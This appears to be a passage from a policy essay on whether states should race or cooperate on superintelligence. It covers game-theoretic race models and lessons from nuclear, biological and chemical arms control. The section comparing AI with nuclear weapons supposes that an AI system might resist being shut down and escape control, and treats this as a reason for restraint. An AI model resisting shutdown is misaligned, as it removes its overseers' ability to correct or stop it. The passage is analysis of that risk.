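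In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for cooperation. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, but argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. If one state's project threatens to end another's nuclear deterrent, the other state has reason to attack the project. A system able to defeat every army would be a disaster if it escaped control, and an advance fast enough to outpace all rivals would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a system that the government controlled would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country.

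They conclude that racing is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would build it only if it expected the other to build it. They argue that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

This is right if most of the extra danger comes from the second racer. In the table's stag hunt, raising q2 from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the confidence A needs from two thirds to one third. But if defeat were as bad as catastrophe, as Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded states believe, A would need to be about 86% sure with q2 at 0.4. The required confidence is higher still in an example of their own. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United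 States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a realist model predicts the United States will build it. To change its mind, inspectors would have to convince it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

Their argument also depends on defensive realism. A state that wants dominance for its own sake may prefer winning to mutual restraint. If it does, and it thinks the risk is low enough, it will race even when it can verify that its rival is holding back.

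In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a different game, the preemption game, to explain why the United States and China are accelerating investment despite acknowledging the danger. Each player would like to wait until the technology is better understood but fears that the other will move first. Tan agrees with Katzke and Futerman about the danger but disagrees with them about whether either government can trust the other to wait, a question that a stag hunt leaves open.

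### How bad is catastrophe compared with defeat?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of an AI race in 2016. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, several teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety lowers a team's score, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing disaster. Each team cuts safety to get ahead, which pushes the others to do the same. More teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely.

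In that model, a team never considers disaster worse than defeat, and at the highest level of enmity it considers the two equally bad. This is a strange assumption about extinction, and it makes recklessness look more rational than it may be. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe assume in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that both states always consider a shared disaster worse than losing. They still find that states take serious risks, because a hated rival's victory can be nearly as bad as disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models races in which a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety. That may describe a company whose product fails, but it leaves out the shared danger of racing towards superintelligence.

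In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and, under winner-takes-all, 0 for losing safely. The harm from a catastrophe is C, which has no upper limit. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. The paper then calculates how large C must be before a state prefers to pause.

For two evenly matched states that are fairly certain superintelligence is possible, its formulas give two thresholds. Each state should pause if its rival pauses and C is at least 1.6, or if its rival races and C is at least about 8.9. Below the lower threshold, both race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between the two, the game is a stag hunt, or Trust. Above both, each state pauses whatever the other does, which is Safe Harmony. If the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and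 2.2, because racing is less certain to bring a benefit.

The threshold against a racing rival is so high because A's choice barely changes the chance of catastrophe. If B races alone, it wins 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 12%. If A races too, the chance is 15%. Even so, a C of 8.9 does not seem absurd for human extinction. A government would reach it if it thought the gap between a safe defeat and extinction was about nine times the gap between victory and a safe defeat.

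The results also depend on the model's definition of a pause. Under its joint moratorium, one of the two states still develops superintelligence, but without risk. A state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. The model therefore compares careful development with reckless development, and is less useful for judging whether states would accept a halt with no end date.

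### Are close races more dangerous?

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A state with a comfortable lead can be careful, but the state behind may still race, which leads to the paper's fourth world, Subversion. For example, if C is 3 and A would win 88% of the time when both states choose the same strategy, then under the model's formulas A should pause even if B races, and B should race even if A pauses.

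This is the opposite of the common worry about treaties that the leader has the most to lose by stopping. It holds because a joint pause leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. If B could use the pause to catch up, A would be less willing to agree to it.

Stafford and his co-authors found that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than a lopsided one. In their model, states learn about a technology over time, and each decides when to deploy it and how powerful a version to deploy. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or one is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety, which they compare to a runner who can still win, but only by cheating. In that case, the danger falls once the laggard catches up.

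This means that export controls could make a race between A and B safer or more dangerous. A mildly hostile B might give up if the controls kept it far behind, but a frightened B kept slightly behind might gamble. The second case looks closer to the relationship that many advocates of racing describe.

*The IAEA Solution* models a bargain that might also secure restraint, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain is self-enforcing because either side can walk away if the other cheats. When technological dominance is very valuable, however, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

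### Can openness and safety research backfire?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which should trouble institutionalists. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that such information gives states less reason to take risks if they learn they are far apart, and more if they learn they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

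But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. They wrote soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

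When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome among the outcomes studied. At moderate risk, racing and pacing, in which firms slow down together, are both stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Pacing is more profitable than racing when the rate of disaster exceeds the profit growth firms give up by slowing down. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

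The two results on information conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses once, so it can use information only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding to each other, so they can use information to punish one that cheats. Inspections are therefore most useful when A still has time to react to the findings. Otherwise, A may learn only that the race is close.

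Models also differ on how safety research affects racing and risk. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms can then advance quickly without taking risks. Stafford and his co-authors found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become willing to deploy powerful versions they would otherwise avoid. If an improvement halves the chance that a system fails but leads states to deploy it three times as often, the total risk rises. They also found that once a technology is safe enough, further improvements always help. This is no reason to avoid safety research, but A should not assume that sharing it with B makes a race harmless.

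Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. More importantly, no firm in their model can win outright, as a state might, and only disaster ends the game. If one side could gain a decisive advantage, the patient response that makes pacing work might come too late. Firms also may not be reliably cautious. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off after achieving AGI.

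### Numbers that no model can supply

A cannot get the real values of q1 and q2 from a model. In the surveys behind the 15% in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Even if these forecasts are right, they are a poor guide to q1 and q2 because they cover the overall danger from AI. A needs to know how much of that danger comes from racing, and how much its own decision to join would add.

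A small error in estimating q1 can change whether A should race. In the worked example, A should race against a restrained B if q1 is 24% and hold back if it is 26%, but nobody can be that precise about the chance of losing control of a system that does not yet exist.

The value of k is no easier to estimate, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A might reject a pause because it cares a lot about relative gains, because it thinks the risk is low, or because it suspects that B would cheat. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a government that guesses wrong could spend years building an inspection system to reassure a rival that rejected the pause because it thought the risk was low.

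A single k may not even fit a whole country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a government is made up of many people playing their own games, and that an American president faces an election every four years. A leader might accept a risk to the whole country for a victory before the next election.

To cooperate, leaders also have to agree on how great the danger is, and know that they agree. Suppose A believes it is in the stag hunt and B believes it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. Abraham and his co-authors assume that both countries see the risks and benefits alike, and acknowledge this as a limitation.

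If A tries to solve the problem by telling B how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, B has reason to discount the warning unless A also does something that would be against A's interests if it did not believe the warning, such as slowing its own project first. This is because if A privately thought the risk was only 10%, it would gain from persuading B that the risk was much higher, since B might then hold back while A raced.

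## Evidence from the control of nuclear weapons

Governments have faced something like A's decision before. Since 1945 they have tried to hand nuclear weapons over to an international body, to limit them by treaty, to stop other countries from getting them, and to refrain from using them. This history doesn't require invented payoffs, because leaders made real choices and historians can read many of the documents. The table shows what each school would have expected given its assumptions, though individual scholars would dispute some entries.

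| Episode | Realist expectation | Institutionalist expectation | Constructivist expectation | Premises it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Neither side gives up the bomb | Failure, unless each side can check on the other | Failure, unless the two stop seeing each other as enemies | Verifiability, relative gains |
| **Limits after 1962** | Agreement only when neither side can gain a useful lead | Agreement on whatever each side can check | Agreement after a common fright | Verifiability, shared danger |
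| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Great powers keep the bomb and press others to do without | Inspections and benefits keep states in | States come to see getting the bomb as illegitimate | Changing interests, verifiability |
| **Non-use since 1945** | Restraint where use would be dangerous or pointless | Restraint that each side expects the other to return | Restraint even where use would be safe and useful | Changing interests |

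### Who should disarm first?

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials were seriously considering giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this became official policy. A State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, decided that inspections alone were not enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The plants would be spread across many countries so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

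President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued for the Authority on the grounds that if nobody else may lawfully do dangerous work, inspectors who find someone else doing it need not ask what it is for. A ban on large AI training runs would have the same advantage. But Baruch also wanted to abolish the veto on punishing violators, and he offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the first step would have been a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable from the United States in return.

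Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Each side asked the other to take the risk first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted information about both before deciding whether to continue. In public, the two sides argued mostly about the veto, which mattered much less because, if a state had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war whatever the Security Council decided.

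The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent inspection bodies in November 1946 and Stalin approved the proposal two days later. A bargain was probably still out of reach, though an institutionalist might read the cables differently. A Soviet scientific adviser had just warned that opposing all inspection made the Soviet case look weak. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

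Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. By mid-1946 the American government had lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The most serious problem was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. In Keohane's theory, information makes cooperation easier, but here the Soviet Union could not safely provide it. Negotiators in 1946 had nothing like the privacy-preserving checks that Harack and colleagues describe for data centres, which are an attempt to avoid this problem.

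Realism predicts the outcome well, but it explains less well how far the proposal got. It implies that a state with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon would not offer to give it up, even on favourable terms. Scientists had campaigned hard for international control, as Haas's theory of expert influence predicts, but their influence did not extend to the Soviet Union.

### Four years of monopoly

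The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until August 1949, is the closest historical case to a test of decisive advantage. The United States gained surprisingly little from it. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union but became more cooperative after he noticed that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 bombs.

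Several American generals favoured preventive war while the United States still had the lead, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten it. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no such war happened. The public was tired of war, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. Officials were also overconfident about how long the American monopoly would last, and one war plan assumed it would last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry to build a bomb quickly and the high-grade uranium, which the United States was secretly trying to monopolise.

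The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a discouraging precedent for preserving an AI lead by withholding chips. Denying the Soviet Union a scarce input delayed its bomb by less than Groves expected, partly because spies such as Klaus Fuchs passed on designs, and partly because the American government published a semi-technical account of the project, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The monopoly also supports the argument in Lawfare that a lead is decisive only if a government is willing to do terrible things with it. Advocates of racing can answer that superintelligence would be far more useful than a handful of bombs carried by slow aircraft. They may be right, in which case the nuclear monopoly provides little evidence about superintelligence.

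Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could have prompted calls for war. If so, American ignorance helped to keep the peace, and under MAIM, watching a rival's AI project closely may not make a state calmer.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. America in fact had more missiles than the Soviet Union, which may have had as few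 as four launchers.

The United States kept building anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. By then the Soviet Union was building many missiles of its own, partly to catch up.

This is strong evidence for the constructivist warning that talk of a race can start one, although the motives behind the talk were ordinary. The weaker side exaggerated to hide its weakness, and American politicians and armed services had reasons to believe it. The episode also supports Mueller's point that leaders' expectations matter more than actual capabilities. Satellites corrected the estimate within about a year, but the build-up continued. Better information about Chinese AI would be useful, but by itself it might not change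 American plans much.

### Limits that each side could check from outside

The Soviet Union's real weakness was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. During the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited hours for each other's messages. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. Agreement took only months, probably because the hotline limited no weapons, needed no inspectors and left neither side worse off.

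In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to tell the two apart, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, would accept two or three. So the three governments prohibited only the tests that each could detect from outside the others' territory. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, which endangered everybody and had alarmed the public for years. It did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

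In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that limited the weapons themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Both agreements prohibited each country from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. Each country could therefore count the other's missile silos without sending anyone there, which solved the problem that had prevented agreement in 1946.

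The SALT I negotiators limited only what satellites could see, so they counted launchers and left out warheads, which are hidden inside the missile. The United States was already putting several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union followed, and the number of deployed warheads rose steeply through the 1970s. A limit on AI training runs could be evaded in a similar way.

On-site inspection came much later. Wasil and colleagues report that the first START treaty, which took effect in 1994, let each side visit suspicious sites at short notice. Inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. A joint commission settled compliance disputes by consensus. Stalin would have rejected these terms, but the two governments reached them after decades of smaller agreements, which is how institutionalists expect trust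 in a regime to grow.

Realists can explain the timing at least as well. The 1972 agreements came when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and neither country could hope to disarm the other. Relative gains mattered less because a few hundred more missiles would not have changed that. Ideas also influenced the decision about missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that there was nothing wrong with defending oneself, and Moscow took some time to accept the American argument that defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. Adler's account of the arms control experts explains where that argument came from. Without parity, though, the experts probably would not have persuaded anyone to sign.

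### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine countries have them. The usual explanation for why so few do is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to get them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are complying. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

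Realists can explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together, and each had allies it wanted to keep from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union was especially anxious about West Germany. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping others out. Outside the treaty, the United States put heavy pressure in the 1970s on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon their weapons programmes.

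The treaty has a mixed record as an institution. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, after which the IAEA obtained wider powers of access in the countries that agreed to them. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and that IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The inspections worked, and Iran was still complying when the United States left the deal in 2018. The stronger party was therefore the first to leave, whereas institutionalists usually worry about the state under inspection. Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

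The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that norms about what it means for a country to have nuclear weapons had changed. France celebrated its first test in 1960 as proof that it was a great power, whereas Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s partly because keeping them would have grouped it with outcast states. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Sweden seriously considered building the bomb but gave up the idea in the 1960s.

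Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory is weaker evidence for constructivism than it appears, because Ukraine did not fully control the weapons, was short of money, and received security assurances in return. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and 2022. Mearsheimer had advised Ukraine in 1993 to keep a nuclear deterrent. Other governments have surely noticed what happened, and a norm that leaves states worse off for following it is unlikely to last. The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to judge, because the states that signed it may not have wanted nuclear weapons anyway. This is more of a problem for statistical comparisons than for historical research.

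The NPT is a better model for some AI strategies than for others. It shows how two rivals can cooperate to keep a dangerous technology from everyone else. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* and Brundage's proposal for securing the leading models are similar. But the treaty did not stop the two rivals from building tens of thousands of weapons themselves. Hatz also notes that critics accuse the nuclear regime of letting a club of advanced states make its own privileges permanent, and would say the same of an AI version.

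### Why has nobody used the bomb since 1945?

Nuclear deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other with nuclear weapons. It does much less to explain why nuclear powers have accepted stalemate or defeat against countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

*The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, follows American decisions from Hiroshima to the Gulf War of 1991 and argues that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons. In 1945 almost no officials doubted that the United States would use the bomb once it was ready. During the Korean War, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained in private that a taboo had formed around the weapon and that the government would have to break it. By 1991 senior officials barely considered using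 nuclear weapons against Iraq. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commissioned a study at the defence secretary's request, found the results unnerving and had the study destroyed.

Dulles provides the most useful evidence because he felt limited by the norm even though he did not share it. But he feared the reaction of allies and the public, which is a practical concern like any other. To separate a taboo from ordinary prudence, a historian needs cases where officials thought that using the bomb would work and be safe, but refused because they thought it was wrong, and such cases are rare. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would do little good in Vietnam and might lead the Soviet Union or China to arm the other side with them. Powell's study found that destroying a single Iraqi division would take a considerable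 number of nuclear weapons.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul argues that leaders have followed a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo, because they worry about their reputation and the precedent they would set. A country that is safer when nobody uses nuclear weapons has good reason not to be the first to use one again. This fits the institutionalist view that states hold back when others do the same, and it explains most of what happened in Korea and Vietnam. Tannenwald's account helps explain the later decades, when officials stopped considering the option at all. Prudence probably came first, and habit and moral feeling were added later, though public surveys raise doubts about how strong the moral feeling is.

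The norm against using nuclear weapons is a limited model for AI because it does not restrict making them. Governments that would not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam kept building them, until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. If an AI system could escape control during training or testing, a norm that restricted only its use would permit the steps that lead to disaster.

### The end of the treaties

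The agreements did not last. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin rejected an American proposal for further cuts in 2013, and talks in 2020 also failed. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

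In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but in January 2026 he said that if the treaty expired, it expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the treaty expired on 5 February without an American reply to the offer. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

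The American government wants China in any new arms control agreement. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads and is making more, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. China has long said that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. As in 1946, the dispute is about who goes first, and the weaker side has more to lose from revealing what it has.

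On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, although Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut first. Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. In the association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball was unimpressed. The three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

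Keohane argued that a regime is easier to keep than to create, and this was roughly true of nuclear arms control for about fifty years, until relations worsened and a third power grew. Realists can fairly claim this as evidence for their view. Contrary to what Snidal's model would suggest, a third competitor has made agreement harder, because any limit that suits the United States and Russia leaves China either far behind or free to catch up. But inspections worked while governments wanted them. Russia stopped them over Ukraine, and the limits lapsed without either side showing that they could not be verified.

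### Where AI differs from uranium and bombs

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that sceptics often dismiss the comparison too quickly because the technologies are so different. Many of these works use the history to describe strategic problems more exactly, to learn what will not work, or to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble a bomb. This defends the comparison well as a source of ideas but less well as evidence, since a policy that worked for missiles may fail for AI because of the differences between them.

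Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but they give off no radiation, so a hidden store is harder to detect. Theft is also a bigger worry, because a stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied. Hatz also cites a more optimistic study by Baker, which argues that governments could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI agreements to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons, if they focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

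Limiting data centres costs an economy far more than limiting missile silos ever did, because a silo has only one use, while the same data centre can serve hospitals and train a cyberweapon. Private companies also own most data centres, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference, which may be the most important for realists. Once a state can be sure of striking back, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, and this made it tolerable to stop at a fixed number. There is no obvious level at which more AI stops being useful. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, there may be such a level, but governments would have to believe this before they accepted a limit.

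The risk of losing control could give states a stronger reason for restraint with AI than they had with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have had many accidents, but a bomb does not resist being dismantled, and a larger arsenal did not make its owner much more likely to be its first victim. An AI system might resist being shut down, and the state that built it might be the first one harmed. A state that believed this would have a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival did, as in the game where restraint dominates. However, the nuclear powers could see the danger much more clearly, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

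Rival states can find it difficult to share even safety methods. Hatz describes a study by Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China. Simple methods were fairly easy to share, but complex ones required close technical cooperation, which risked exposing how each side's weapons worked. American and Chinese laboratories would have the same worry if a method for controlling an AI system also showed how to build a better one.

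The timing of nuclear arms control may be the hardest part to apply to AI. The superpowers agreed to limit their arsenals 27 years after the first bomb, when both had more than enough weapons and had badly frightened themselves. They could wait that long because the danger lay mostly in using the weapons. If the danger in AI lies in building the system, A and B would need to agree before either had built it.

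## Evidence from biological and chemical weapons, ozone and genetic engineering

Nuclear arms control mostly limited weapons that both sides already had. Governments went further with some other technologies, banning a whole class of weapon or phasing out a profitable chemical, and biologists have sometimes held back from experiments that nobody had yet done. Comparing these cases helps to separate the effects of verification, interest and norms. The Biological Weapons Convention established a norm without inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention established a norm and provided inspectors. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave states material reasons to join. Biologists' restraint depended on little except the opinion of their colleagues and funders.

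### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It has no inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues explain that members share information voluntarily and consult one another about suspected violations.

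The Soviet Union signed the convention while it was expanding its own programme. It decided on the expansion between 1969 and 1971, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The new programme used genetic engineering, for example to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics, and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it under cover of the drug industry. By either of two widely differing estimates, it was the largest such programme in history. *Biological Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a peak of 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total at about 70,000, including 40,000 in Biopreparat, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

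Other governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain, and Alibek followed him to the West in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had violated the convention. Russia promised Britain and the United States access to the sites, but it never opened the military institutes, and under Vladimir Putin it again denied that an offensive programme had existed.

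This should worry anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose secret AI research, as MIRI's draft treaty does. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the first important defection came 17 years after the convention was signed. An open society would probably leak sooner. But the programme also kept secrets from its own staff, and Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about top-level decisions.

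Because the archives are closed, any explanation of why the Soviet leadership expanded its programme just as the Americans gave theirs up is partly guesswork. Zilinskas thinks distrust played a large part. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When Soviet officials toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. In the late 1960s the Americans had also run a disinformation campaign which falsely implied that they had a secret programme. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, two historians think the campaign may have strengthened Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

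The episode is a problem for defensive realism. Glaser argued that a state can show peaceful intentions by giving up offensive forces, and the United States did so publicly, letting journalists watch it destroy its biological weapons. This failed to reassure the Soviet government, because it could not check what American universities and companies were doing and its intelligence services had reasons to exaggerate the threat.

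Distrust was only one of the causes. Soviet molecular biology lagged far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Haas's theory of expert influence fits this case surprisingly well, since uncertain officials let a scientist tell them what the country needed. His advice, however, led to an arms programme.

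Realism explains the Soviet decision best, though it doesn't account for Ovchinnikov's budget. Institutionalists would reply that a treaty without inspections was bound to fail in this way, so the case is weak evidence about treaties that have them. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, which the United States refused to support in 2001, partly because inspections might have exposed companies' secrets. Fluegel (2025) describes a deeper problem in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. The same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, so some experts have concluded that true verification may be impossible. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would pioneer an AI verification system for the convention, but Fluegel had seen no further action by December.

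The working group on strengthening the convention decides by consensus and holds its last session on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of August. The remaining text includes some of the hardest points. The United States had raised questions about whether verification measures should be legally binding, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute over exports in which some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. An AI treaty that restricted chips would probably run into the same dispute.

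Constructivists can point out that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and CBW Events gives the convention against them much of the credit. The norm may have helped, but these weapons are slow to act and hard to aim, and most governments had little use for them anyway.

AI resembles biology in that the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes. A large data centre is much easier to find than a fermenter, and a few companies build the leading AI systems, whereas thousands of laboratories work with microbes. States would be far more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement, though, because no other technology would make up for giving up advanced AI. The United States could give up germ weapons with little loss of security because it had nuclear ones.

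### Inspectors, stockpiles and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites and can investigate alleged violations. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another's territory, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly to protect their exports.

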